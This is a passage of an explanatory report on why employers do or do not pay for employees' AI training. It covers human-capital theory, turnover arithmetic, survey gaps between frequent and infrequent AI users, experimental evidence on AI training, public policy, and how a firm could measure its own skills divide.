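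Suppose a worker produces 30,000 a year, and a general course that costs 5,000 would raise this to 36,000. (The numbers are invented.) In a perfectly competitive labour market, other employers would offer her up to 36,000 after the course. Her own employer would have to match them and would have nothing left over to recover the 5,000. It will therefore provide the course only if she pays for it, which she can do by accepting 25,000 during the training year. Becker writes this as

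*W*₀ = *MP*₀ − *C*

where *W*₀ is the wage during training, *MP*₀ is what the worker could have produced that year without training, and *C* is the cost of the training, including lost output.

Becker argued that workers have a reason to pay for general training themselves. Nobody can use a skill without the consent of the person who has it, so workers can count on higher wages later. He was replying to an older argument that firms train too little because rivals can hire away workers they have trained. Becker said this is a problem only if the firm pays for the training.

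An employer that pays for firm-specific training loses its investment if the worker quits, and a worker who pays for it loses hers if the employer dismisses her. Becker therefore expected employers and workers to share the cost and the return. The employer pays trained workers somewhat more than they could earn elsewhere, which makes them less likely to leave.

### When employers pay for general training

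Many employers pay for general training, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tried to explain why in *Beyond Becker* (1999). They point to American temporary-work agencies, which taught computer and clerical skills for free to people who had no obligation to stay. They also discuss German apprenticeships, which follow a set curriculum and end in an outside examination, so the skills are largely general. Even on very cautious assumptions, German firms with more than 500 employees spent about 7,500 marks on each apprentice in 1991, after subtracting the value of the apprentice's output. On the same assumptions, smaller firms made a profit.

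They explain that changing jobs takes time and effort, so employers can pay workers less than they produce. Suppose the worker in the earlier example is paid 90% of the value of her output. Before the course, she earns 27,000 and her employer keeps 3,000. Afterwards, she earns 32,400 and her employer keeps 3,600. The employer gains 600 a year from a general skill, so it may be willing to pay for the course.

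It is not enough for the wage to be below output. The gap also has to grow as the worker becomes more skilled. If her wage rose to 33,000, her employer would still keep 3,000, exactly as before, and would gain nothing from training her. In Acemoglu and Pischke's notation, a worker with training *τ* produces *f*(*τ*) and earns *w*(*τ*), and the training costs *c*(*τ*). An employer that pays the whole cost stops at the point where

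*c*′(*τ*) = *f*′(*τ*) − *w*′(*τ*).

An employer pays for training up to the point where the cost of a little more equals the resulting increase in output minus the increase in the wage. In Becker's competitive market, training raises the wage as much as it raises output, so the employer pays for none of it.

Several things can widen the gap between what training adds to a worker's output and what it adds to her pay. Other employers may not know how much training she has had or how able she is, so they don't offer her the full value of that training. Minimum wages and union agreements can have a similar effect because they raise the pay of the least skilled, so pay rises less after training. General skills may also be worth more when combined with knowledge of one firm. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of software, which is more useful to an employee who knows exactly what her division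 is trying to achieve.

### AI skills as general training

Most AI skills are general. An accountant who learns to give a chatbot clear instructions and check its answers can do the same for another employer, often with the same chatbot. Becker's theory therefore predicts that she will pay for the training. But she also needs to know which of her company's figures are unreliable and which data she may not upload, and that knowledge makes her AI skills more valuable to her current employer than to others. Her ability to check a chatbot's work is also hard to prove in a job application. Under Acemoglu and Pischke's theory, both facts give her employer some reason to pay for the training.

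The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard suggests that the gap between output and pay may be real for ordinary AI use. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, while the average effect on earnings was at most about 1%. If they spent the saved time on more work, their employers kept most of the gain, but they may have taken longer breaks instead.

Specialist skills such as machine learning fit Becker's theory better. Employers name these skills in job advertisements and seem to pay a premium for them, so a company that trains its own specialist may soon have to match an outside offer.

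### How turnover affects the return

Suppose training costs an employer 1,000 and brings it 300 a year, after any pay rise, for as long as the worker stays. These amounts are invented. If 19% of trained workers leave at the end of each year, the expected return per worker is

300 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 300 / 0.19 ≈ 1,580.

If 30% leave each year, the expected return is 300 / 0.30 = 1,000, and the employer only breaks even. The two rates are similar to the shares of all workers and of front-runners who told PwC they were very likely to change employers within a year, though fewer may actually leave. The table shows how much the result depends on the departure rate and two other assumptions.

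| Expected return on training that costs 1,000 | All workers (19% leave) | Front-runners (30% leave) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 1,580 | 1,000 |
| Only half as many leave | 3,160 | 2,000 |
| Each later year's gain discounted by 5% a year | 1,310 | 900 |
| Skill useful for only three years | 740 | 660 |

Front-runners bring a lower return in every row, but the difference nearly disappears if the skill soon becomes obsolete. That is a real possibility with AI. PwC's Barometer finds that the skills employers ask for change twice as fast in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. *How AI is changing early careers* (Brown, 2026) reports that just over a quarter of 9,394 entry-level workers believed that at most half of their current skills would still be relevant in three years. If skills don't last, cheap training that pays for itself within months is worthwhile for almost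 any worker, but an expensive course may not be, even for one who stays.

Turnover doesn't seem to explain why reported access fell in 2026. In 2024, 28% of workers said they were very or extremely likely to change employers (Carrier Management, 2024). If that figure is comparable with the 19% in 2026, workers had become more likely to stay, which should have made employers more willing to train them.

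The example also suggests that employers would train front-runners less than other workers. The same conclusion follows from the model in Acemoglu and Pischke's *Why Do Firms Train?*, which links high turnover with little training. Yet front-runners report the best access to training of any group.

### Larger gains from skilled staff

Employers may train front-runners more because each front-runner gains more from training. If 30% leave each year, a front-runner would have to bring in 474 a year instead of 300, or 58% more, to match the return of 1,580. Becker thought more able people would get more training for this kind of reason.

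Experiments with AI give this explanation only limited support. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that gave people with very different levels of education equal access to AI and a basic introduction to it. AI narrowed the productivity gap between them, although the quality of their AI use still varied with education. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, the least skilled agents also gained most.

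In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject by themselves with either traditional materials or a chatbot. The gains from the chatbot were very uneven. People's skill in questioning it and checking its answers predicted how much it helped them, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. This helps to explain why front-runners get more out of AI, but it is a poor reason to give them more training, since the people who lack this skill have the most to learn.

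These studies measure performance on particular tasks, while an employer cares about money. A 5% improvement by someone who produces 200,000 a year is worth 10,000, while a 15% improvement by someone who produces 50,000 is worth 7,500. An employer could have good reason to train its most productive staff first, even if AI improves beginners' work by a larger percentage.

### Training as a way to keep people

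Training can also pay for itself by making workers more likely to stay. Suppose a front-runner costs 20,000 to replace, and a course that costs 1,000 lowers the chance that she leaves within a year from 30% to 25%. The employer saves 1,000 on average in the first year (5% of 20,000), which covers the course even if she learns nothing useful. For someone who costs 4,000 to replace, the same reduction would save only 200.

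PwC encourages employers to see training as a way to keep workers. PwC's Pete Brown said in 2024 that employees were placing an "increased premium" on organisations that invest in their skills, according to Carrier Management. But this doesn't show that training makes employees less likely to leave.

General training can also make workers more likely to leave, because it makes them more attractive to other employers. Becker's example is the American military, which paid for much of its staff's training but didn't match civilian wages afterwards. The more useful people's skills were in civilian life, the less likely they were to re-enlist. Well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. An employer that trains its front-runners in AI without raising their pay could lose them in the same way.

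### Jobs that give people practice

Training is worth more in jobs where people use what they learn. If an analyst can use AI for half of her work and a warehouse worker can use it for a twentieth of his, their employer will probably gain much less from giving him the same course, however able he is. The 2025 survey found that daily AI use was almost four times as common among office employees as among manual workers.

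*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) examines how employees of a multinational used generative AI for human-resources matters. How much they benefited depended on whether the system suited their work, preferred language and information needs, and whether they could get support. A system designed for English-speaking office workers who are confident with computers may therefore be of little use to other staff, even if everyone has a login.

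This is a convincing reason for employers to concentrate AI training on front-runners. It explains less well why the engine room lacks access to learning resources in general, since a warehouse worker can learn to maintain machinery or manage a team.

### Workers who look for training

Some of the gap in access to training may come from workers' own behaviour. A person who searches for courses and asks her manager for time to attend them will find more training than a colleague who waits for an invitation, even if their employer treats them alike. The same person may also be more likely to experiment with AI and apply for other jobs. She would then have all three traits that PwC finds among front-runners, even though none caused the others.

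Age could produce a similar pattern. Becker noted that younger people change jobs more often and get more training. In PwC's UK results for 2025, younger employees were nearly twice as likely as older ones to be learning new skills, and Generation Z was the most likely to seek better pay or a different role in the next year. If front-runners are younger than average, age could partly explain both their better access and their plans to leave. Accounts of the 2026 survey don't give the groups' ages.

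Good access to training may also turn people into front-runners. Suppose an employer picks ten workers by lottery for a long AI course, and six of them become front-runners. A survey would then show that front-runners had unusually good access to training, although the employer never favoured them. PwC's survey can't distinguish this effect of training from favouritism because it doesn't follow the same workers over time.

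### Employers that provide both AI and training

The gap could also arise between companies rather than within them. In *Global Talent Trends 2026*, published by the international accountancy body ACCA, 43% of respondents said their employer offered opportunities to learn about AI. ACCA concludes that this support leads employees to use AI more. But companies that offer such training may also have bought better software and hired people who were already keen to use AI.

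Suppose one company gives 80 of its 100 employees the training they need, and another gives it to 40 of 100. Both choose people without regard to their skills. The first company has 30 front-runners and the second has 5. Across both companies, 74% of front-runners get the training they need, compared with 57% of everyone else, even though neither company favours front-runners.

That 17-point gap is well below the 40 points between front-runners and the engine room. With these two companies, the gap could reach 40 points only if every front-runner worked at the first and every engine-room worker at the second. PwC's result therefore probably comes partly from differences between companies and partly from differences in jobs, rank and workers' own initiative.

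### Weak returns from AI

Employers also have to decide how much to spend on training in total, and many had seen little financial benefit from AI. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) reports a survey of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories, conducted between 30 September and 10 November 2025. PwC weighted the global results by the size of each country's economy. Of the executives, 12% said AI had brought both higher revenue and lower costs, 33% reported one or the other, and 56% reported no significant financial benefit. Only 30% were confident about their company's revenue growth over the next year, down from 56% in 2022.

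Executives who see no return from AI may be reluctant to pay for training in it. Yet the return may be poor partly because employees have the software but haven't been taught to use it. PwC's *Leading through uncertainty* (2026) advises chief executives to treat spending on skills as a source of growth instead of a cost. Only 22% of chief executives in the same article said their business was highly exposed to a lack of key skills, so most may not see training as urgent.

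The survey partly supports PwC's advice. Executives who had seen both benefits were two to three times as likely as others to have built AI extensively into their products, sales or decisions. But PwC doesn't report how much training those companies provided, and successful companies can more easily afford ambitious AI projects.

### Plans to hire fewer junior staff

In the same survey, 49% of chief executives expected AI to reduce junior hiring over the next three years, and 12% expected it to reduce senior hiring, according to The Star's *AI is splitting the job market in two, PwC study shows*. In the survey's Bangladeshi edition, about three in ten expected fewer mid-level positions, which is close to the global share, according to The Daily Star's *One-third of local CEOs expect AI to cut junior jobs*.

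In a survey by the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the New York Stock Exchange, 43% of 415 chief executives planned to cut junior roles or give them less emphasis within two years, up from 17% a year earlier, according to VCPost's *More Companies Looking To Slash Junior Roles in Shift Driven by AI* (2026).

The consultancy EY-Parthenon got a very different result when it asked 1,200 chief executives about hiring in general. Brightmine reports in *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring* that only 20% expected AI to reduce it, down from 46% in 2024. Both results can be right, because a company can replace ten graduate positions with ten for experienced staff and still hire as many people as before. All three surveys record executives' expectations or plans, which may change.

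### How junior tasks teach people

A company that hires fewer juniors has fewer people to train. AI can also make it harder for the juniors it does hire to learn. The Star quotes Brown as saying that AI is "removing some of the routine work that once acted as an apprenticeship". A junior auditor who checks hundreds of invoices learns what a normal one looks like, which helps her notice a suspicious one later. If AI checks the invoices and passes on only the doubtful cases, she has to judge the exceptions without having seen the ordinary ones. Juniors can lose this kind of learning even if the company doesn't cut its training budget, because training budgets rarely include it.

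Routine work also helps to pay for training. In the German figures from 1991, an apprentice cost an employer almost 30,000 marks a year and did work worth about 12,000, which left a net cost of about 18,000. If AI could have done that work for almost nothing, the apprentice's contribution would have disappeared and the net cost would have risen by two thirds. Apprentices could have accepted lower pay to make up the difference, as Becker's theory suggests, but few young people can live on much less.

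Employers already seem to want juniors who need less teaching. According to The Star, PwC found that AI-exposed entry-level positions requiring skills such as judgement and leadership have grown by 35% since 2019, while those that don't require them have shrunk by 10%. New employees must learn judgement before they start, and it is not obvious who will teach them.

A single company can avoid the problem by hiring experienced people from its competitors. About a third of the executives in the Oliver Wyman survey said they would prioritize mid-level workers. But those workers learned their jobs as juniors somewhere, and if every company hired this way, there would eventually be too few of them. According to Acemoglu and Pischke, companies provide less training than would be best for all of them together because part of the benefit of general training goes to a worker's future employers, who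 didn't pay for it.

AI could make up for some of the lost practice. In the customer-support study, the AI assistant helped beginners catch up with more experienced agents, but the beginners still handled every customer's problem themselves. A beginner can't learn in the same way from tasks that AI completes without her.

### Concentrating training or spreading it

An employer with a limited budget has a sound economic reason to concentrate training on the workers who gain most from it. If an analyst would use the skills from an AI course every day and a receptionist would use them once a month, giving both the same course for the sake of equality wastes money. The workers who get the training may also pass on what they learn, which would give the employer some of the benefits of training everyone without the full cost.

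PwC's reply, according to Woollacott, is that the engine room does most of an organisation's day-to-day work and should get more attention. Training four times as many people also costs about four times as much, so the group's size alone doesn't settle the matter. A better argument is that most front-runners already have what they need. If an employer gave 100 extra courses to front-runners at random, about 21 would reach someone who lacks learning resources, compared with about 61 in the engine room. If the courses help only people who lack resources, each of those front-runners would have to gain almost three times as much as an engine-room worker for the two choices to be equally good.

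Higher turnover among front-runners gives employers more reason to train workers in the engine room. But workers also need practice, and a course in AI does little for those whose jobs give them no chance to use it. An employer would have to change those jobs as well as pay for the course.

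## Which kinds of training and support build AI skills

PwC recommends that employers keep developing daily AI users without neglecting other workers, and that they redesign work as well as provide training. Adrian Tait, a consulting partner at PwC Jamaica, told the Jamaica Gleaner that employees across the workforce need relevant training, opportunities to use new tools and clear communication about how their jobs are changing. PwC had already advised redesigning work in its 2025 survey, when it blamed "piecemeal adoption" for disappointing productivity gains and urged employers to go "far beyond training".

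In PwC's survey, engine-room workers report less access to learning resources and less reward for learning. PwC has not compared employers that followed its advice with similar employers that didn't, so the survey doesn't show that its remedies work. The advice on redesign rests mostly on judgement. *The workforce reinvention matrix* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Marthle du Plessis of PwC in South Africa, who believes the organisations gaining most from AI are those "rethinking how work gets done" and giving people room to experiment. Only 41% of African chief executives say they have a clearly defined plan for AI, and 26% consider their investment sufficient, but these figures don't show that having a plan would help.

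Some independent evidence supports redesign. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month experiment in which half of 7,137 workers, chosen at random, received an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. People who used it spent less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but they need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Giving tools to individuals may therefore leave much of their working day unchanged.

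### Use, skill and output

Training and support can change how much people use AI, how skilled they are with it, or the quantity and quality of their work. Weekly email tips may get staff to use a chatbot more often without making them any better at it. A good course might even lead workers to send fewer messages, because they get a usable answer on the first try.

Anand defines skill with AI as a set of practical habits, including writing precise requests with a clear goal and checking the answers for accuracy, bias and relevance. These habits are different from knowledge of the subject. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, AI narrowed the gap in output between people with different levels of education, but differences remained when they did a follow-up exercise without it, so their underlying skills had converged less than their results.

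AI can also hinder learning. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The developers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

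An employer may not mind if its staff can't do a task without AI, as long as AI is always available. But someone has to notice when AI's answer is wrong, and that usually takes knowledge of the subject.

### Access to tools and time to practise

Access to AI tools comes before every other kind of support, because workers need the tools to practise. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access to Training* (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026) reports that a sizeable share of American workers in a November 2025 New York Fed survey considered AI training important. A significant share of employers did not provide AI tools or training in how to use them.

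Workers often don't use the AI tools they are given. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that workers with access to an AI tool used it in 41% of weeks, with company averages ranging from 6.3% to 75%. Some of that difference must come from the kind of work people do, since a company full of analysts has more use for such a tool than one full of technicians. The paper also suggests that the organisation's training and support are likely causes.

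Time to practise is meant to help workers find out which of their tasks AI does well. In 2025, PwC recommended providing resources for experimentation and guiding employees towards a few initial uses, so that they don't have to start with an empty chat window. Experimental evidence suggests that even a short trial can change habits. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to a randomly chosen group among 453 college-educated professionals for a writing task. Those given ChatGPT were twice as likely as the others to use it in their jobs two weeks later, and 1.6 times as likely two months later.

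That experiment dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release, when many professionals had never used a chatbot. The same session would probably have a smaller effect today, since most office staff have already tried a chatbot. It could still show something new to those who haven't, many of whom are probably in PwC's engine room.

Longer experience also seems to help. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) examined how employees rated Microsoft's Copilot assistant over time at an organisation with 550 licences. Scientific staff were reserved and partly neutral at first, but later rated its effect on their productivity and workload much higher. Administrative staff were positive from the start and changed less. The paper attributes the increase to learning and habit, and recommends training designed for each kind of work. But these are the employees' own ratings, and the software may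 have improved in the meantime.

### What instruction adds

Training workers on their own tasks has two plausible advantages. They don't have to work out how a general example applies to their job, and they know the subject well enough to judge the AI's answers. For example, a payroll clerk practising on last month's payroll is more likely to notice an invented tax rule than a similar error in a marketing exercise.

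There is little good evidence on which kinds of instruction work, partly because most experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) instead gave everyone the same tool and varied the instructions. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, recruited 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. at an "AI Training Day" and put them into 194 pairs, split evenly between two programmes.

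In the first task, each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in its part of the company. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan by video and ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. These pairs produced far fewer documents, and their documents were of lower quality.

This seems to reflect a problem with the procedure more than with working together. Of the 165 people in that half whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner online and 51 met but didn't use Copilot together. Only 37, or 22%, did what the instructions required. An employer considering a similar workshop should first check that people can complete the steps in the time available.

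In the second task, each employee worked alone to write a response to concerns about AI, such as privacy and job losses, after taking one of two lessons. Those who had worked freely in the first task got a standard lesson in Copilot's features, while the others learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it context and improving its answers over several exchanges. The thought-partner lesson was associated with better documents, but only at the top of the quality range. If that result holds up, this kind of training could raise the average while widening the gap between strong and weak users.

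This result may not hold up. The standard programme ran in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, so the researchers can't fully separate the effect of the lesson from the time of day or from a frustrating first task. They had only 210 documents to analyse from 388 people. An AI model graded the documents, and its scores were sensitive to length. Everyone received some training, so the experiment can't show whether either lesson was better than none.

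Training can make results worse if it leads people to trust AI too much. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of those who worked without AI found the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well.

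Current models would probably solve that problem, but they still make mistakes, and as their answers improve, people have fewer chances to learn to doubt them. A course that shows only successful examples could lead participants to repeat the consultants' experience. Trainers could easily include a few tasks on which the AI fails and ask participants to find the error, although the consultants' experiment didn't test that.

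### Larger trials of training

Two registered trials should provide better evidence. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) describes one, in which researchers planned to randomly assign about 10,000 employees of a large European bank to four equal-sized groups.

| | No training session | Short training session |
|---|---|---|
| No emails | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Emails that encourage use and share examples | 2,500 | 2,500 |

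With this design, the researchers can estimate the effect of the training, the effect of the emails and whether the two work better together. Suppose 40% of the first group use AI regularly, 45% of those who get only emails, 50% of those who get only training and 65% of those who get both. Emails would then add 5 points without training and 15 points with it, so an employer that tested emails by themselves would underestimate them. (The percentages are invented, and the registry entry contains no results.)

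The bank trial mainly measures use. Its primary outcome is the number of messages that employees send to OpenAI's tools, followed by the number of days on which they send any. Secondary measures cover use in weeks five to eight, which should show whether the effect fades, and messages to Google's Gemini, to check whether people merely switch tools. The entry lists no direct test of employees' skill or the quality of their work. Three of the eleven investigators work for OpenAI, which benefits if customers use its products more, whether or not this improves their work.

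*A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026) describes a trial at a global bank that is more directly relevant to employers. It tests whether training improves the performance of people who already have access to AI, in a job that depends on personal relationships. The researchers randomly assign whole groups of employees to training, which reduces the risk that trained people will teach colleagues in the comparison group. The trial runs until June 2027.

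### Colleagues, managers and rewards

People learn much of what they know about using AI at work outside formal courses. *Beyond Training* (2025) examines how employees in the United States learn to use Copilot through trial and error, their own exploration and conversations with colleagues. A colleague who does similar work can show exactly what she asked the AI and what she had to correct, but she can also pass on bad habits, such as pasting confidential data into a public chatbot. This kind of research is useful for designing peer groups, but measuring the groups' effect would require comparing teams that have them with teams that don't.

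Encouragement from managers can reassure people that they are allowed to use AI and that their employer expects them to spend time on it. In the Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard, 83% of workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots had done so, compared with 47% of workers without such encouragement. Differences in use between demographic groups were also smaller where employers encouraged it. Encouragement may not explain the whole 36-point gap, because companies where chatbots are most useful have the most reason to encourage them, and their staff would probably have used them more anyway. Even if it did, the effect would be on use, not on skill or output.

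Direct managers may be better placed than executives to encourage workers. In PwC's survey of 1,733 workers in five African countries, 66% trusted their direct manager and 55% trusted top management. According to Gibson, workers who trust their leaders and managers are more likely to develop new skills. This may be because trust makes people willing to try things, or because managers earn trust by making time for their staff to learn.

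Rewards are meant to give people a reason to keep using what they have learned. In Austria, only 9% of workers feel valued and rewarded for using AI effectively, according to APA-OTS. Even if all of them are among the 60% who use AI at work, they make up 15% of users. Rudolf Krickl, who heads PwC Austria, concludes that companies need to create incentives.

Yet the share of Austrian workers who use AI rose from 40% to 60% in a year when hardly anyone felt rewarded for using it, so many people evidently start without a reward. Rewards might matter more for later effort, such as redesigning a process or teaching colleagues, but PwC's figures don't show whether they do. Employers would also have to choose carefully what to reward, because a bonus for frequent use will lead people to use AI even for tasks they could do faster by themselves.

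### Sophos as an example

The cybersecurity company Sophos combines several of these kinds of support, according to Fiona Ho in Canadian HR Reporter. It first gives everyone access to AI to experiment with. Employees then consider what they could do differently in their jobs, especially which lower-value work they could hand to AI.

Sophos offers separate but complementary courses for employees and managers. The courses start from problems people already have at work rather than from a tool's features. In one module, on having too many meetings and too little time to concentrate, participants rethink meetings using AI summaries, video recaps and optional attendance.

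The module covers meetings, which did not change when workers in the six-month experiment received AI individually. An employee can let AI summarise a meeting, but she can't skip it unless her manager agrees. Training both makes that agreement more likely, which is a good reason to have the two courses.

Sophos also runs groups in which employees show each other their work. Ho considers these groups important for building confidence in people who are falling behind. She also expects employees to show some initiative, and calls this "meeting in the middle". This approach is reasonable, but it favours people who already have the confidence and spare time to join in. A support engineer with a full queue of customers, for example, may not have time to attend.

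The approach fits what is known about access, practice and work-specific training, but Ho's account includes no measured outcomes, such as how many employees took the courses or whether they spent less time in meetings. It is unknown whether the approach has narrowed the differences between Sophos's employees.

### Workers who don't want to use AI

All of this assumes that people want to learn. Training programmes often overlook employees who, in Emmanuelle Vaast's view, are resisting AI rather than just behind on it. She finds them at all levels, not only among junior or older staff.

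How training can help workers who object to AI depends on their reasons. A lawyer who thinks chatbots invent court cases may change her mind after seeing how a current system cites its sources and how to check them. She may also be right about some of her tasks, and a good course should then confirm her doubts. The consultants who trusted GPT-4 with a problem it was unsuited to would have done better if they had been more skeptical.

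Training is much less useful to an illustrator who objects to how AI companies obtained their training data, or to a call-centre worker who believes she is helping to build her own replacement. A course may even worry the call-centre worker more by showing her how much AI can do. She needs to know what will happen to her job, and only her employer can tell her. Clear communication, which Tait recommends alongside training, helps her more than another lesson in writing prompts.

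An employer can also mistake other obstacles for resistance. In an earlier survey by Humlum and Vestergaard, Danish workers often said they didn't use ChatGPT because their employer restricted it or because they needed training. These workers would look much like resisters in the company's chatbot usage log.

The trial at the European bank may help show whether employees who don't use AI lack knowledge or are unwilling. Its "laggards" have access to AI but haven't made it part of their work, and the researchers describe such people as reluctant or overwhelmed. If a short course gets many of them to use AI and keep using it, lack of knowledge was probably holding them back. If neither the course nor the emails have much effect, some may have decided against using AI, though others may have jobs in which it is of little use.

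### Public measures

Governments can pay for training themselves or require employers to provide it. The European Union has required it since 2 February 2025, when Article 4 of its AI Act began to apply. As adopted in 2024, the article requires companies that develop AI systems or use them professionally to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate these systems for them. Companies must take into account these people's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they will use the AI. The article doesn't prescribe a course, number of hours or exam.

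In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty on companies with a duty on member states and the Commission itself to encourage AI literacy. An employer's obligations differ greatly between the two versions, so a company should check the text currently in force.

Even the stricter wording would do little to help much of PwC's engine room. It covers people who deal with AI systems, so an employer that gives a chatbot to its analysts but not its warehouse staff has to train only the analysts. The law also defines literacy largely as understanding AI's opportunities and risks well enough to use it in an informed way. A worker can meet that standard after a lesson on privacy and false answers without learning to do any part of her job better.

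Publicly supported courses can reach people whose employers offer no training. The UK government announced in January 2026 that it aimed to give 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030, working with technology companies that provide free courses. It had counted one million completed courses since June 2025, but fewer than a million people may have taken part, because one person can take several. Some of the courses last less than 20 minutes, which may be enough to get someone started but leaves little time to practise.

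Singapore's SkillsFuture programme subsidises courses in many subjects, and in 2024 it gave citizens aged 40 and over an extra credit of 4,000 Singapore dollars. About 555,000 people took training with its support that year, though most were presumably not studying AI. Workers can choose courses without their employer's approval, which helps those whose managers would rather not pay for skills that workers could take to another employer. However, people who already like to learn are the most likely to use a credit.

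Enrolment figures can't show whether either programme improved anyone's skills or work. When a course has more applicants than places, governments could find out by allocating the places by lottery and comparing the winners with the losers a year later. Free online courses have no limit on places, but a government could invite a random half of a group and compare everyone it invited, whether or not they enrolled, with the other half.

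### How an employer could measure its own divide

An employer that wants to know whether its own divide in AI skills is closing needs to measure access to training, use of AI and performance on real tasks, separately for each job level, before and after it changes anything. Suppose a company gets these results. (The figures are invented.)

| | Non-managers, before | Non-managers, after | Managers, before | Managers, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
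|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the learning resources they need | 45% | 55% | 65% | 70% | 20 points | 15 points |
| Use AI every week | 30% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 20 points | 15 points |
| Average score on a work task, out of 100 | 60 | 62 | 70 | 76 | 10 points | 14 points |

The gaps in access and use have narrowed, but the gap in performance has widened. From its survey and software logs alone, the company would have concluded that the divide was closing. Judging by the task scores, managers seem to have gained more from using AI, perhaps because their course was better or they had more chances to practise.

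The test task should resemble the job. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) tested law students on spotting the legal issues in a case. An insurer could similarly test staff on old claims whose errors it already knows. Anand tested people before and after their training with questions that overlapped but were not identical, so that they couldn't succeed by remembering the answers. A sensible test would also include one task done without AI, to check whether people are losing knowledge they need, and one on which AI tends to make mistakes.

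Comparing scores before and after training can still mislead, because the software improves and people learn on their own. The employer can allow for this by training a randomly chosen half of its teams first and the rest six months later. If the average score rises from 60 to 68 in the trained teams and from 60 to 65 in the teams still waiting, the training accounts for about 3 points of the 8-point rise.

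Small companies will struggle to detect effects of that size. With 100 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between two percentages near 50% is about 14 points, so only a very large change in the share of regular users would be detectable. The European bank can compare 5,000 people with 5,000, which reduces the margin to about 2 points. A smaller employer could pool its results with others in the same industry or repeat the exercise with each new group of trainees.

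*AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a trial of AI tools among sales and support staff at a large technology company, tracks how many employees take up the tools, how many leave and what they learn later, with separate results by skill and length of service. Employers have a particular reason to record who leaves, since PwC's front-runners are more likely than average to be planning a move. If a company's best AI users resign, the gap between its strongest and weakest staff will shrink even if nobody has learned anything. Comparing the same people's scores before and after, and reporting separately on those who left, would keep the company from mistaking that for progress.
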